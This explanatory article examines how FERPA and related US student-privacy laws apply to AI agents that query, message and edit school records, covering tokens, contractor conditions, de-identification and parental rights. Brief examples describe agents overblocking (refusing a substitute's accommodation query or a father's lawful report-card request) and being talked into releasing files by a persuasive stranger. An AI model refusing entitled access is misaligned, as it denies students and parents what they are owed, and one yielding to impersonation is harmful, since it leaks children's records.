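# Student records privacy law and AI agents in US school systems

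## What do student-records laws protect, and what does an AI agent do inside a school system?

Federal and state student-records privacy laws in the US govern who may see the information schools keep about students and what recipients may do with it. The main federal statute, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), dates from 1974, when schools kept most of that information in filing cabinets. They now keep it in databases, and software companies have begun to connect AI agents to them. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to look up data and take actions, as well as produce text. A teacher can ask one for a guardian's phone number or tell it to message every student who failed a quiz.

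Such an agent can fail in two ways, and the law bears on both. Leakage is giving student information to a person or system not entitled to it. For example, a father asks about his son's suspension, and the agent tells him the name of the other boy in the fight. Overblocking is withholding information from a person who is entitled to it and needs it. For example, a substitute teacher asks which students get extra time on a test, and the agent refuses because the answer involves disability. A girl who is entitled to extra time then takes the test without it.

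### The laws and whom they bind

FERPA applies to schools, districts and colleges that receive money from U.S. Department of Education programs, which covers nearly every public school. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), a legal overview for members of Congress, describes two central duties. Schools must let parents see their children's education records, and must not release those records without the parents' written consent unless an exception applies. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entry to college. The Department's Student Privacy Policy Office investigates complaints, and the Department can ultimately cut off a school's federal funds. Parents cannot sue under FERPA, because the Supreme Court ruled out such suits in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). Judges therefore seldom interpret the statute directly,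 and much of its practical meaning comes from the Department's guidance.

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) gives states money to educate children with disabilities, on conditions that bind the states and their school districts. A team that includes the parents writes an individualized education program (IEP), a plan of services, for each eligible child. IDEA has its own confidentiality rules, but they use FERPA's definition of an education record, so both statutes cover an IEP.

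Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal funds. It covers some students whom IDEA does not, such as a child with diabetes who needs no special instruction but has to check her blood sugar during an exam. Schools usually list such a student's accommodations in a 504 plan. Accommodations are changes, such as extra time, to how a student is taught or tested because of a disability. Section 504 requires schools to carry out the plan, but it is a civil-rights law with no general code on student records, so the plan's privacy protection comes mainly from FERPA.

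The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, binds companies rather than schools. If a commercial website or online service is aimed at children under 13, or its operator knows it is collecting their information, the operator must tell parents what it collects and get their consent first. COPPA covers what a service collects online from the child, so it matters for a tutoring bot that a ten-year-old types into, but much less for an agent that only staff use to query a database.

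State student-privacy laws add to these rules and vary considerably. Many regulate vendors directly, for instance by forbidding them to sell student data or use it for targeted advertising. Others, such as Connecticut's, specify what a district's contracts must contain. The Congressional Research Service cites Connecticut's statute as an example of a state law that may restrict a disclosure FERPA would allow.

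### Records, identifying information and disclosure

An education record is directly related to a student and maintained by a school or by a party acting for it. FERPA's regulations cover records in any medium, including handwriting, video and computer media, according to the August 2026 version of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal rules. Grades, class schedules and discipline files qualify. K-12 health records do too, although some people expect medical privacy law to govern the school nurse's files.

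One exclusion from the definition of education records covers a teacher's private notes, as long as they serve only as a memory aid and nobody else but a temporary substitute can see them. A teacher who pastes those notes into a shared AI tool may well turn them into education records. Whether an agent's output is an education record depends partly on whether the school "maintains" it. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that quizzes which students grade for one another are not yet education records, because the school does not maintain them. The Court took the word to suggest something kept in a records room or a permanent secure database. If a district or its vendor stores the transcript of a session in which a counselor asked about a named student, the transcript looks like a maintained record, more so than a reply that disappears when the window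 closes. *Owasso* was about classroom papers, though, so it is uncertain how far its reasoning applies to chat logs.

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that identifies a student directly, or that would let someone in the school community identify the student with reasonable certainty. Names, addresses, student numbers and fingerprints are PII, and so is a description such as "the only ninth-grader who uses a ventilator." Under the regulation, whether information is PII also depends on who requests it. If a reporter asks for the discipline file of the quarterback who was in Saturday's car crash, and the school reasonably believes that the reporter knows who he is, the file is still PII even without his name.

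Schools may still release some identifying information, called "directory information", such as a name, phone number, photograph or grade level, once they have given public notice and let parents opt out. A phone number may therefore be releasable for one child but not for another. An agent can't tell which from the number alone, so it also needs the family's opt-out record.

Disclosure means releasing PII from education records to a party, or giving that party access to it, by any means. Under the regulation's wording, permitting access is enough, even if nobody reads the record. A district therefore needs parental consent or an exception to open a connection through which an outside company can reach student records, even if no teacher has used it yet. Districts usually look to the exception for school officials, which can cover contractors under certain conditions.

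### Where the data sits

Most of the structured data is in the student information system (SIS), the district's main database of enrolment, grades, attendance, contacts and often disability flags. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *PowerSchool (SIS)* put the statewide database at more than 1.5 million student records as the state prepared to move to a rival product, Infinite Campus. PowerSchool says its customers include more than 90 of the 100 largest American districts.

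Teachers run their courses in a separate system, the learning management system. Instructure's Canvas is a leading example. It holds assignments, submissions, grades and messages between teachers and students. It can also reveal a student's disability even if no record mentions it. If a quiz allows the class 60 minutes and one student 90, anyone who can read the settings can infer that the student has a disability.

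Special-education staff commonly keep evaluations, IEPs and service logs in a separate case system that fewer people can open. The SIS may contain only a flag that a student has a plan, while the case system records what the plan grants. An agent with access only to the SIS can therefore tell a substitute teacher that a student has a 504 plan, but not whether the plan grants extra time or a seat near the door.

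Email also accumulates student information, such as an IEP sent as an attachment, a mother's account of a diagnosis, and the nurse's reply. A database can hide its disability field from the attendance clerk, but a mailbox has no such fields, so anyone who can search it can read all of this.

### How an agent handles a request

Suppose a third-grade teacher asks an agent for the phone numbers of all her 25 students' guardians. The agent has a link to Clever, a platform that passes class lists from school databases to learning apps. Boomi's *Clever MCP connector*, the documentation for one such link, lists the available tools. With them, the agent would proceed roughly as follows.

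The application sends the model the teacher's request along with descriptions of the tools. The model cannot access the database directly, so it produces short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, here `getSectionsForTeacher` with the teacher's identifier. The application passes that text to the connector, the software link through which an agent reads from or writes to another system. The connector attaches a credential and sends the request to Clever's servers, which check what the credential permits and return the teacher's sections. The application adds them to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output. The model then calls `getStudentsForSection`, which returns 25 names, and calls `getContactsForStudent` once for each student. After 27 calls, it writes its answer. If the teacher had asked it to contact the families and the connector had offered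 a messaging tool, the last step would have been an action, messaging the families, instead of a written answer.

Many connectors, including this one, follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to a model. The list of tools can vary with the user. For example, Learning Commons runs an MCP connector for academic standards, and according to its documentation, an agent discovers the tools that a user's access status allows.

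The families' details are in the model's context before it writes anything for the teacher, including details the answer will leave out. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, those details have also left the district's systems. Filtering the final answer can't undo this. Glama's *Canvas MCP Server*, the directory entry for a volunteer-built Canvas connector, describes an optional filter that replaces names with codes, such as "Student_" plus a string of characters, before the data reaches the AI application. The filter covers "supported identity fields" and certain patterns in students' writing. An essay about being the only refugee in the eighth grade could still identify its author after filtering, and that text would remain PII under FERPA's definition.

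### Whose permissions the agent uses

Every call runs under some account's authority, and that account determines which records come back. Take the question "Which students have a 504 plan?"

If the agent uses the teacher's own login, the answer should cover the students whose plans she could look up herself. The standard method is OAuth. *OAuth2*, Instructure's developer documentation for Canvas, describes how it works. The teacher signs in to Canvas and approves the application, and Canvas gives the application an access token, a string of characters that lets it make later requests as her. The token lasts an hour, but the application can renew it without asking her again. The documentation warns that storing a token is in many ways equivalent to storing a password.

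A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Districts create these accounts so that software can do jobs such as copying enrollment data overnight, and an account may be able to read every student's records in the district. If an AI agent queries the database through a service account, the database can return every 504 plan it holds. Every request reaches the database under the same account, regardless of who is using the agent, so the agent's own software has to distinguish a kindergarten aide from the superintendent each time.

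An administrator's token is a personal credential with a similarly wide reach, and it can usually change records as well as read them. If someone puts it into a shared tool, everyone who uses the tool gets the administrator's powers. Activity logs will not help much afterwards, because anything done with a token appears to be its owner's doing, according to the University of Missouri System's *Canvas user API token policy*. The policy also says that tokens bypass both single sign-on and multi-factor authentication. Missouri does not give tokens to students, rarely grants them to staff, and describes AI tools that ask for them as a growing risk. It also reports that Instructure will withdraw this kind of token in the first half of 2027, with no certain replacement.

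According to ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026), an attacker stole an API key (a credential for software) from Instructure in May 2026 and began extracting data. The attacker had planted code in a support ticket, and the code ran in the browser of the support worker who opened it. No AI agent was involved, but the attack illustrates the risk of credentials with wide access, since a server accepts a credential no matter who presents it.

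The user's own login is the safest of these arrangements, but it sets only an upper limit on what the agent can reach. Databases grant access by role, while FERPA's school official exception depends on legitimate educational interest, which means needing to see a record to do one's job for the school. A counselor may be able to open 400 files when the task requires only one. Having to open files one at a time restrains people somewhat, and an agent removes that restraint. This is a reason to scope agents, which means limiting the records, fields and actions an agent can reach for a given user and task.

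### What products can do, and how many schools use them

The documented connectors differ most in whether they can change data. Boomi's connector to Clever offers 44 tools, all of which only retrieve information. The user logs in once, and the agent then acts on that user's behalf. This read-only access is still broad, since one tool returns all the students in a district and others return guardians' contact details.

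The volunteer-built Canvas connector can do much more. Glama lists up to 128 tools, though the default setup has fewer, including one that grades many submissions at once and one that messages students. The connector uses the user's own Canvas token, so it stays within that user's Canvas permissions. According to its release notes, successive versions fixed a flaw that let requests bypass the authorization check on student submissions, added a preview before messages are sent, and made shared servers read-only unless the operator allows changes. The developers also shut down their public server because they considered it unsafe to run one without an access gate. Another volunteer project on Glama puts its 18 tools for managing courses, sections and enrolments on a separate server from the 79 for daily teaching and grading, which is a simple form of scoping.

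Instructure sells an agent of its own to both schools and colleges. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas* describes a product that acts on a user's behalf through more than 500 Canvas APIs (the interfaces through which programs operate Canvas), and that stays off until an administrator enables it. One task that ListEdTech describes is to find every student who scored under 70% on a quiz and send them review materials. That combines a read of grades with a message to students in a single instruction. (Instructure paid the author's travel to the conference where it showed the product.)

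Universities have begun to link general-purpose assistants to their systems through connectors. The University of Pittsburgh's *Claude for Education available Connectors* states that each connector uses the current user's permissions. In the May 2026 version, a connector to Snowflake, a data warehouse, was live, while a read-only connector to Microsoft 365 email and files was listed as "coming soon".

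The best-known assistants for K-12 teachers mostly connect to teaching materials. The AI company Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026 with links to curricula and lesson-building tools, though at least one partner tool also reports on student progress. The launch post originally included examples of analysing student data, but in August the company replaced them with de-identified examples and explained that using identifiable student information requires authorization from the school or district. The same day, it released a district version with single sign-on, role-based access and a privacy agreement held by the district, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026). Teachers can also schedule the agent to run tasks every afternoon with nobody watching.

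A catalogue of products gives little evidence of how much they are used. Glama's *PowerSchool MCP Server* describes a connector through which students could check grades and attendance, but notes that it has no deployable release. Instructure claimed in December 2025 that more than 30,000 educators were already using its Canvas agent. This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of those educators work in K-12 schools or let the agent work with grades.

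The best independent evidence is *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of 607 school technology leaders that their association, CoSN, ran between January and March 2026. A quarter of them had never heard the term "agentic AI", and 36% said they could explain it. The share of districts developing custom AI tools rose from 15% to 22% in a year, and the share preparing their identity and access systems for AI rose from 4% to 7%. The survey did not cover how many districts had connected an agent to student records, and there seems to be no published figure for this. THE Journal's *Teacher Workload and Staff Vacancies Remain Top Challenges for Schools* (2026) reports a separate survey in which 57% of respondents said educators in their district use AI to draft communications. Drafting a letter does not require access to the student information system, so this figure is at best a sign of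 where agents might be used next.

However, Los Angeles, the country's second-largest school system, barred students from using AI tools for the 2026–27 school year while it reviews its policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

If agents are reaching student records at scale today, the most likely and least conspicuous route may be staff AI productivity suites such as Gemini or Copilot. CoSN found that 54% of districts had initiatives to give these suites to administrative and support staff. Depending on how a district configures them, the assistants can search staff email and shared files, which contain copies of IEPs. Only 34% of districts had updated their data-privacy policies for AI.

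## When may a school let an AI agent read records without parental consent?

FERPA requires parental consent unless an exception applies. Under the regulations, which the U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* page reproduces, a parent must sign and date the consent, and it must specify the records, state the purpose of disclosing them and identify who will receive them. Parents can sign electronically if the system authenticates them and records their approval. A line in an enrollment packet agreeing to "the use of educational technology" would probably fail because it doesn't specify any records.

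Hardly any district could run an agent on parental consent alone. If 9,400 of 10,000 families sign, the agent has to avoid information about the other 600 families' children wherever it appears in class lists, gradebooks and email threads. A teacher who asks the agent which students are missing a lab report would get an incomplete list and might not know it. Districts therefore rely mainly on the school official exception, which permits disclosure but does not require it. FERPA itself gives a right to see records only to parents and to students who have taken over their parents' rights, so it allows a district to deny an agent access altogether.

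### The conditions for an outside company

A school's employees qualify as school officials for the records in which the school has determined that they have a legitimate educational interest. A contractor, consultant or volunteer can also qualify, under further conditions. The Department explained those conditions in the Federal Register (2008) when it responded to public comments on the rule that introduced them.

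The outside party must perform a service or function for which the school would otherwise use employees. Some commenters called this requirement too restrictive, but the Department kept it so that the exception would not extend to any vendor that wants records to help it sell something. It reasoned that FERPA already covers records kept by a person "acting for" a school, which describes a contractor doing the school's work but not a salesman. For example, an insurance company that wants student ID numbers so that it can offer car insurance discounts would not qualify. The school need not ever have employed anyone to do the work, so a district with no staff lawyer may still share records with outside counsel.

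An agent that compiles attendance figures or looks up guardians' phone numbers easily meets this condition, because clerks do that work now. One that uses reading scores to pitch paid tutoring to parents looks more like the insurance company.

The school must also have direct control over how the outside party uses and maintains education records. The Department gave the example of a school that requires a contractor to keep records in a particular manner and make them available to parents on request. The school does not need to control the rest of the company, which remains an independent contractor. FERPA also does not specifically require schools to verify that a contractor has the resources to protect the data. One commenter wanted a stricter standard, borrowed from financial-privacy law, that would have required schools to choose capable contractors and bind them by contract. The Department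 thought this unworkable, partly because schools would have needed a formal contract with every parent volunteer.

For web and email services, the Department said that the service agreement should bar the provider from using or disclosing PII except as the school specifies. Under later guidance, a provider's terms of service can sometimes establish direct control, according to the Congressional Research Service. But terms that the provider can change at any time seem a weak basis for control.

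With an agent, direct control depends on details such as how long the vendor keeps transcripts, whether its engineers can read them, and whether it can find everything it holds about one child. Schools have at most 45 days to answer a parent's request to inspect records, so if a transcript on the vendor's servers is an education record, the district must be able to retrieve it within that time.

The recipient may use the information only for the purpose for which the school disclosed it. The recipient may pass it to another party without the parent's consent only if it does so for the school, the further disclosure itself fits a FERPA exception, and the school meets a recordkeeping rule. The school must tell the recipient about these limits.

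Finally, the school's annual notice to parents must give its criteria for who counts as a school official and what counts as a legitimate educational interest. The notice need not name individual vendors. According to the Department, it is legally sufficient if it sets out the school's policy on contractors. But a notice that defines a school official as "a person employed by the district" excludes an AI vendor, whatever the vendor's contract says.

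### Reasonable methods and the district-wide token

A school must use "reasonable methods" to ensure that school officials obtain access only to records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. It can use physical locks, software permissions or a written policy, but if it relies on policy alone, the policy must be effective.

A parent who commented on the 2008 rule described district software that let all school officials open the IEP of every special-education student. The Department replied that the reasonable-methods provision already dealt with this problem and that the complaint showed why schools need adequate controls.

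Suppose an AI agent has a district-wide access token that can retrieve every individualized education program (IEP), and its instructions tell it to discuss only the students of whichever teacher is asking. Those instructions don't limit what the database returns, so they work like a written policy, and the district would have to show that the policy is effective. It is harder to show that a language model will follow its instructions than that a database will enforce a permission.

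Wide access can be lawful, but the token's reach has to match the tool's function. A company hired to host the SIS holds every record in it. An overnight program that checks for truancy needs attendance data for the whole district, but not the counselors' notes. A tool that helps teachers with their own classes can work through each teacher's login, so a district-wide token is hard to defend.

The regulation places this duty on the school, but in a statement about student data and elections, the U.S. Department of Education described it as also binding third parties that act for colleges. A vendor that carelessly designs a permission system may therefore share responsibility with its customer.

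Schools must also use reasonable methods to identify and authenticate anyone they disclose PII to, including their own staff. If five people in the front office share one login to an agent, the district can't tell which of them is asking or whether that person needs the record.

### Who is the school official?

FERPA's regulations define a "party" as an individual, agency, institution or organization. Software is none of these, so under the regulations' wording an AI agent cannot itself be a school official. *Logged In, Left Behind* (Clarke, 2026), a law-journal essay, describes schools using a contract clause to designate a commercial AI platform as a school official, but legally the designation would have to apply to the company behind the platform.

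If the software runs entirely inside the district, one could instead treat the agent as a staff member's tool, much like a search box, and consider only the staff member's access to the records. If a company's servers receive the records, the company's access has to be considered too.

A vendor's status as a school official does not settle every question about who may see student records. If it did, anyone with a login could lawfully see whatever the vendor is allowed to hold. Most guidance on online services still starts from the vendor. *Statement of Cody Venzke* (Venzke, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee for the American Civil Liberties Union, counts technology platforms among school officials and describes them as receiving student data as agents of schools.

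Under the reading that best fits the regulation, the vendor must meet the contractor conditions for the service it provides, and the person who reads the agent's answer must also have a legitimate educational interest in that particular record. If an attendance clerk asks for a counselor's notes and the agent supplies them, the district has made an improper disclosure to the clerk, even if its contract with the vendor is fully compliant.

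Scheduled tasks are a harder case because nobody is requesting the records when they run. The legitimate educational interest presumably has to come from both the employee who set up the task and whoever receives the output. If the employee moves to another school in October and the task keeps emailing her the old school's grades, she still has access to records she no longer needs.

### One query, step by step

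Suppose a high-school counselor asks a contracted AI agent to find a summer algebra course for a junior who failed the class and uses a wheelchair. The agent's vendor rents its language model from another company. The connector to the student information system (SIS) runs on the district's server, and the agent can search the web. The table shows where the student's information goes at each step.

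| Step | Who receives PII | Status under FERPA |
|---|---|---|
| The counselor types the student's name, grade and disability into the agent | Agent vendor | Disclosure, if the details come from education records. The school official exception can cover it. |
| The vendor sends the request to the model | Model provider | Redisclosure, on the cautious reading. It needs an exception of its own. |
| The connector retrieves the student's address and schedule from the SIS | Nobody outside the district | No outside disclosure yet |
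| The connector passes them to the vendor's application | Agent vendor | Disclosure, under the same exception |
| The application adds them to the model's context | Model provider | Redisclosure again |
| The agent sends a search query to the web | Search company | Redisclosure, if the query identifies the student. Probably no exception applies. |
| The agent gives its answer | The counselor | Disclosure to a school official, who needs a legitimate educational interest in this record |

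If another company ran the connector, that company would receive PII too, and the district would need an exception for it.

The model provider's position is less settled than it may appear from the table. In 2008 commenters asked how direct control affects subcontractors and "third- or fourth-party" hosting companies. The Federal Register gives only the general answer that the school must ensure its contractor does not redisclose records except as directed. A vendor might argue that sharing records with the model provider isn't redisclosure, because the regulation lets a recipient's "officers, employees, and agents" use the information, and the provider is its agent in the legal sense, meaning someone authorized to act for it. It is safer to treat a separate company as a separate party. The provider must then meet the contractor conditions itself, and the district controls it through the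 vendor's contract.

It is also unclear whether the district has to record the model provider's involvement. FERPA generally requires schools to keep a record of who has received a student's PII, but disclosures to school officials are exempt. When a commenter asked for an audit trail covering contractors, the Department called the idea overly burdensome and unworkable. Yet the provision that lets a recipient pass information on also requires the school to comply with a rule about naming the further recipients and their interests. A lawyer could read the exemption as covering every recipient or only the first. The district can avoid this question with little effort by naming the model provider in the contract and in its own records. Doing so does not create a log of which records the agent opened, but FERPA does not expressly require one.

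The web search carries the most legal risk. A search for "wheelchair-accessible summer algebra course in Dayton" identifies nobody. If the model adds the student's street address to find a course nearby, the query contains PII and goes to a company that probably has no agreement with the district. The counselor may see only the list of courses, not the query. Even if the school has designated addresses as directory information, that would not cover the detail about her disability.

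### A consumer account, a contracted service and a district's own model

Whether a school may use a model without parental consent can depend on the account. A teacher's personal account with a consumer chatbot is the hardest to fit within the school official exception. The school must determine who has a legitimate educational interest, and a teacher doesn't make that decision for it by accepting the chatbot's terms at home. The district can't control how long the company keeps her chats or whether the company trains on them, and it can't retrieve them if she resigns. If she pastes in an IEP, the school has probably disclosed it without consent. Terms of service might establish the direct control that the exception requires, but only if they limit use and redisclosure, and the district must also have approved the service for this purpose.

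A service under a district contract can meet every condition, but only if the agreement defines the function, restricts use to that function, and covers the model provider and any other company behind the product. A business subscription that a principal buys on a school credit card may have better default terms than a consumer account, but it needs the same checks.

A district could also run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. No outside company then receives the records, so the district has no outside disclosure to justify. It must still use reasonable methods to limit access. If its agent shows a football coach a psychological evaluation he has no need to see, the district violates FERPA, just as it would with a commercial agent. A web search by the agent can also still send PII outside the district.

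"Self-hosted" can also mean running on a rented cloud server, or on a local server that a support company can access remotely. In 2008 the Department considered the physical location of a contractor's service irrelevant as long as the contractor met the conditions. By the same logic, a cloud or support company that can access the records needs to meet those conditions too.

### Why removing names is not enough

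Releasing de-identified records does not require the exception for school officials. A school, or a company that has received records from one, may release them without consent after removing all personally identifiable information and reasonably determining that nobody could identify a student from what remains. That determination must account for repeated releases and for other information that people can reasonably get. The regulation therefore requires considerably more than removing a list of identifiers, which is how Clarke describes the standard.

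An AI agent that gives out only statistics can still reveal information about individual students, especially in small groups. Suppose a member of a parents' council asks an agent on Monday how many fifth-graders have an IEP, and it answers seven. She asks again on Thursday, after one boy has moved away and nothing else has changed, and it answers six. Neither number identifies anyone, but she can infer from the two answers that the boy had an IEP. Even a single answer can be enough to reveal students' results. If a school has three eighth-graders who are learning English, and the agent reports that all three failed the state test, anyone who knows the children knows how each of them did.

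Someone preparing an annual report can look through the tables for groups like these. An agent may answer hundreds of separate questions without access to what it told the previous person, so perhaps no one ever judges the releases together. A minimum group size of five would stop the agent from reporting on the three eighth-graders, but not from giving both IEP counts.

De-identified records are often impractical for everyday work because staff usually need to know which student an answer concerns. A school can replace names with codes before sending text to the model and restore the names afterwards, but the coded text is de-identified only if the remaining details don't identify the student either. FERPA has a special rule for coded student-level data, but it applies to education research, and the code may not be used for any other purpose.

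Directory information excludes most of the records that make an agent useful, such as grades, daily attendance and discipline. A school may also limit the release of directory information to particular recipients or purposes, and must then follow those limits. If the district's notice allows the release of phone numbers only to the parent-teacher association, an agent can't give them to a tutoring company, even for families who never opted out.

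A list of names can also reveal the criterion used to select them. For example, a booster club might ask for the names of all students who receive free lunch. Each name could be directory information, but the list would reveal who gets free lunch. The regulation forbids releasing directory information without consent when non-directory information helps identify the student. An agent that checks each output field against a list of permitted fields would miss this, because the sensitive fact is in the request.

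Student ID numbers can count as directory information only if nobody can use them to open education records without a password or some other proof of identity. If an agent shows a report card to anyone who enters the right ID number, the school can no longer treat that number as directory information.

An AI agent can also apply a family's opt-out too broadly. The opt-out limits the release of directory information, but staff who need a record still have access as school officials. Parents also cannot use it to stop a school from disclosing a child's name or school email address in a class the child attends. An agent that treats the opt-out as an instruction to hide the child would wrongly omit the child from the teacher's class list.

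### Training models on student records

FERPA limits use as well as access, so a vendor that holds records lawfully may still be barred from training a model on them. The Congressional Research Service concludes that providers may use records only to perform the function the school outsourced, which generally prevents them from selling the information or reusing it for another purpose. Training a general model for sale to other customers looks like another purpose. In 2008, one commenter worried that a contractor serving several institutions might use their records for activities unrelated to its service. The Department of Education answered that schools must ensure contractors keep to the purposes the school specified.

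It is less clear whether a vendor may tune an agent on one district's transcripts so that it handles that district's course codes better. This is arguably part of the service if the contract allows it and the vendor doesn't reuse the tuned model elsewhere. A clause that lets the vendor use data "to improve our services" could cover both tuning for the district and reuse elsewhere, so districts should make it more specific. Training also makes direct control harder, because a company can delete a transcript when the district tells it to but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it.

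FERPA has a separate exception for studies that organizations conduct on behalf of schools, including studies to improve instruction. It requires a written agreement. The organization must also destroy the PII once it is no longer needed for the study, which makes the exception a poor fit for a permanent commercial product.

Using properly de-identified data is a more plausible way to proceed without consent, and it is the one that worries Clarke. Clarke cites research in which people re-identified supposedly anonymous education data by combining it with other sources. A dataset that allows this may never have met FERPA's standard for de-identification. Clarke also objects that a model trained on de-identified behavior still learns the patterns of real students and applies them when it tutors students or predicts their risks. FERPA does little to restrict this because it protects information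 that identifies a student, not patterns drawn from many of them.

### Is the exception too loose?

More broadly, Clarke objects that the school official exception dates from a time when records were static and a school could plausibly supervise the limited number of employees involved. Now a contract clause can make an AI company a school official, and the company then handles student data with little oversight. Clarke cites Denmark, where regulators in 2022 banned a municipality from using Google's classroom tools because the municipality's contract with Google did not stop the company from processing student data for its own commercial purposes. Clarke argues that FERPA permits such processing.

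The last point is overstated. FERPA forbids contractors from using records for their own purposes, and calling a company a school official in a contract does not give the school direct control. However, Clarke is right that FERPA requires no outside review before a school deploys an AI system. Danish regulators examined the contract and acted, whereas an American district decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and a mistake will probably go unnoticed unless someone complains.

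The arguments for the exception are mostly practical. The Department's examples of possible school officials include bus drivers, nurses, student interns and parent volunteers. If they needed each family's consent to see records, one refusal could leave a child off the bus driver's list of stops. A refusal could also keep a child out of a gradebook hosted by an outside company. Venzke, who speaks for a privacy advocacy organization, describes FERPA's exceptions as narrow and regards the limits on purpose and control as an important foundation for AI in schools, though not a comprehensive framework.

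Clarke would also keep the exception, but proposes that Congress put vendors under the same obligations as schools, ban them from training commercial models on student data, and let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the rules. The disagreement is therefore mainly over who should check that vendors meet the conditions. Clarke has the better case on this point, because much of what matters with an agent happens inside the vendor's systems, where a district can see little beyond what its contract entitles it to.

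The Department has been planning to revise the FERPA regulations, which it last amended significantly in 2011. According to EDUCAUSE's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025), a summary by a higher-education technology association, the Department aimed to publish a proposal in January 2026 that would clarify the definition of an education record and update the rules on disclosure without consent. A July 2026 agenda moved the target to September, and the law firm Nixon Peabody lists disclosures to third-party vendors among the proposal's subjects. No proposal appears to have come out by early December 2026. Agenda dates are not binding, and a proposal would still have to go through public comment before the rules changed.

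Districts have to apply the existing rules to AI agents largely by analogy. The Congressional Research Service noted in June 2026 that AI may raise novel privacy issues, but the Department of Education guidance it relies on for online vendors dates from 2014 and 2020. That guidance covers online learning software and remote classes, so districts have to work out for themselves how it applies to a model provider used by one of their vendors.

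## What changes when the agent sends messages, writes records or answers parents?

When an agent looks up a phone number for a teacher, the teacher can notice before dialing that it belongs to the wrong family. If the agent also sends the message, the mistake may go unnoticed until the wrong family receives it. An agent that can write to the student information system (SIS) may create a false entry that other staff then rely on. If parents can ask the agent questions directly, the school also has to consider FERPA's other main duty, which is to show parents their children's records.

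### Messages are disclosures

FERPA's definition of disclosure covers any means of communication, so a voicemail from an automated attendance line counts as much as an email. The definition excludes only the release of a record to the party that provided or created it. If a mother emails the school a doctor's letter, sending it back to her is not a disclosure, but the school needs consent or an exception before the agent emails it to a tutoring company.

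A message can disclose information that isn't in its text. If a teacher asks an agent to send review materials to every student who scored under 70% on a quiz, and the agent sends one email with eleven families in the "To" line, each family learns which other students did badly. A teacher who approves a preview of the email won't catch this unless the preview shows how the message is addressed.

If the agent confuses two guardians called J. Martinez and sends one of them a suspension notice about the other's son, the school has disclosed the record without consent. FERPA doesn't require the school to tell the boy's family about the mistake. But the school must record the disclosure, and his parents may inspect that record, so the district needs a way to find out when a message has gone to the wrong person.

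A district is unlikely to lose its federal funds over one misdirected message. In *Gonzaga*, the Supreme Court said that FERPA addresses institutional policy and practice rather than individual disclosures, and that schools can keep their funding if they "comply substantially." But an agent that always picks the first contact on the list will misdirect messages for every family whose first contact is wrong, which looks much more like a practice than a secretary's isolated mistake in addressing a letter.

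### Who is the recipient?

The duty to authenticate recipients applies to parents and students as well as staff. When the Department of Education adopted this rule in 2008, its examples of suitable methods included passwords, PINs, security questions, smart cards and biometrics, all of which depend on something that only the right person knows or has. A chat message claiming to be from a student's mother doesn't qualify, and neither does the student's birthday, which classmates know. The login therefore has to establish who is asking before the model receives the question, because a persuasive stranger can get the file if the model identifies people from the conversation alone.

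After an agent confirms who someone is, it still has to check what that person may see. The contact list in a student information system often includes both the child's parents and people with no rights under FERPA, such as a neighbor who picks the child up on Thursdays. FERPA's regulations define a parent as a natural parent, a guardian, or someone acting as a parent in the absence of either, so a grandmother who is raising the child may have full rights.

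Mistakes are common when a student's parents are separated. A school must give full FERPA rights to either parent unless it has evidence of a court order, state statute or legally binding document that specifically revokes them. An order giving the mother custody does not by itself revoke the father's rights, so an agent that refuses to show him a report card because the SIS lists "custody: mother" is overblocking. It would be leakage if the agent showed him the report card after a judge had ended his access to school records.

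The agent can't distinguish these cases from the custody field alone. Someone has to read the order and enter its effect on records access in a form the agent can use. Some orders will still need a person's judgment, for example when a father keeps his right to see records but must not learn the mother's new address, which is on the enrollment form. The school can send an ordinary message, such as a field-trip reminder, to one parent only, because FERPA gives each parent a right to inspect records, not to receive a copy of every email.

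A student's eighteenth birthday changes the legal basis for messages the agent may have been sending for years. From that day on, a weekly grade report to a senior's parents needs the student's consent or an exception. One exception lets the school keep informing parents who claim the student as a dependent on their taxes, but doesn't require it to. The agent can't tell from a birth date whether a student is a dependent. If it stops every report at 18, it would cut off many parents whom the school could lawfully keep informed, and if it never checks whether consent or an exception applies, it may disclose grades without a legal basis.

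At 18, a student gains the right to see her file, including anything the counselor has put in it. FERPA doesn't prevent schools from giving younger students access to their records, so an agent may tell a 15-year-old her grades if the school allows it. Checking age isn't enough for students who take college courses while still in high school. If a 16-year-old does this, her parents keep their rights over her high-school records, but she holds the rights over her college records.

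### Entries that other people rely on

A teacher tells an agent, "Mark Jordan absent today." There are two Jordans in the class, and the agent marks the wrong one absent. By noon the attendance software has texted his parents. At the end of the month the absence counts toward a truancy letter, and in March another agent includes him in a list of students with poor attendance. Each later step works as intended but relies on the false entry.

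An error in a disability field can do more harm. If an agent clears the flag for a student's 504 plan while cleaning up duplicate records, a substitute who checks the SIS will conclude that the student has no accommodations. Correcting the SIS won't necessarily correct the copy that another system made overnight. If the student moves, the error can also reach the next school, since FERPA lets a school send records without consent to a school where the student seeks to enroll.

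FERPA has no general rule that entries be accurate or that a person approve them. It relies largely on parents to find mistakes and ask for changes. To trace a mistake, the district needs to know whether an agent made the entry and on whose instruction. The student information system won't show this if it records only the account owner's name. A district can also restrict by contract what an agent may write. IDEA imposes separate duties if an agent drafts part of an IEP.

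### Are prompts, outputs, memory and logs education records?

Using an agent creates new documents. The vendor may store a transcript of the user's prompts and the agent's answers. Some agents also save notes from one session, called "memory," for use in later ones. Logs list the tools the agent called and the records it opened. FERPA's rules on access and disclosure apply to any of these that are education records.

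The first part of the test, whether a document directly relates to a student, is often easy to apply. A counselor's prompt asking for a letter about Maya's panic attacks plainly relates to her, while a log entry showing that the server restarted doesn't relate to any student. It is less clear whether an entry showing that the agent opened Maya's health file directly relates to her.

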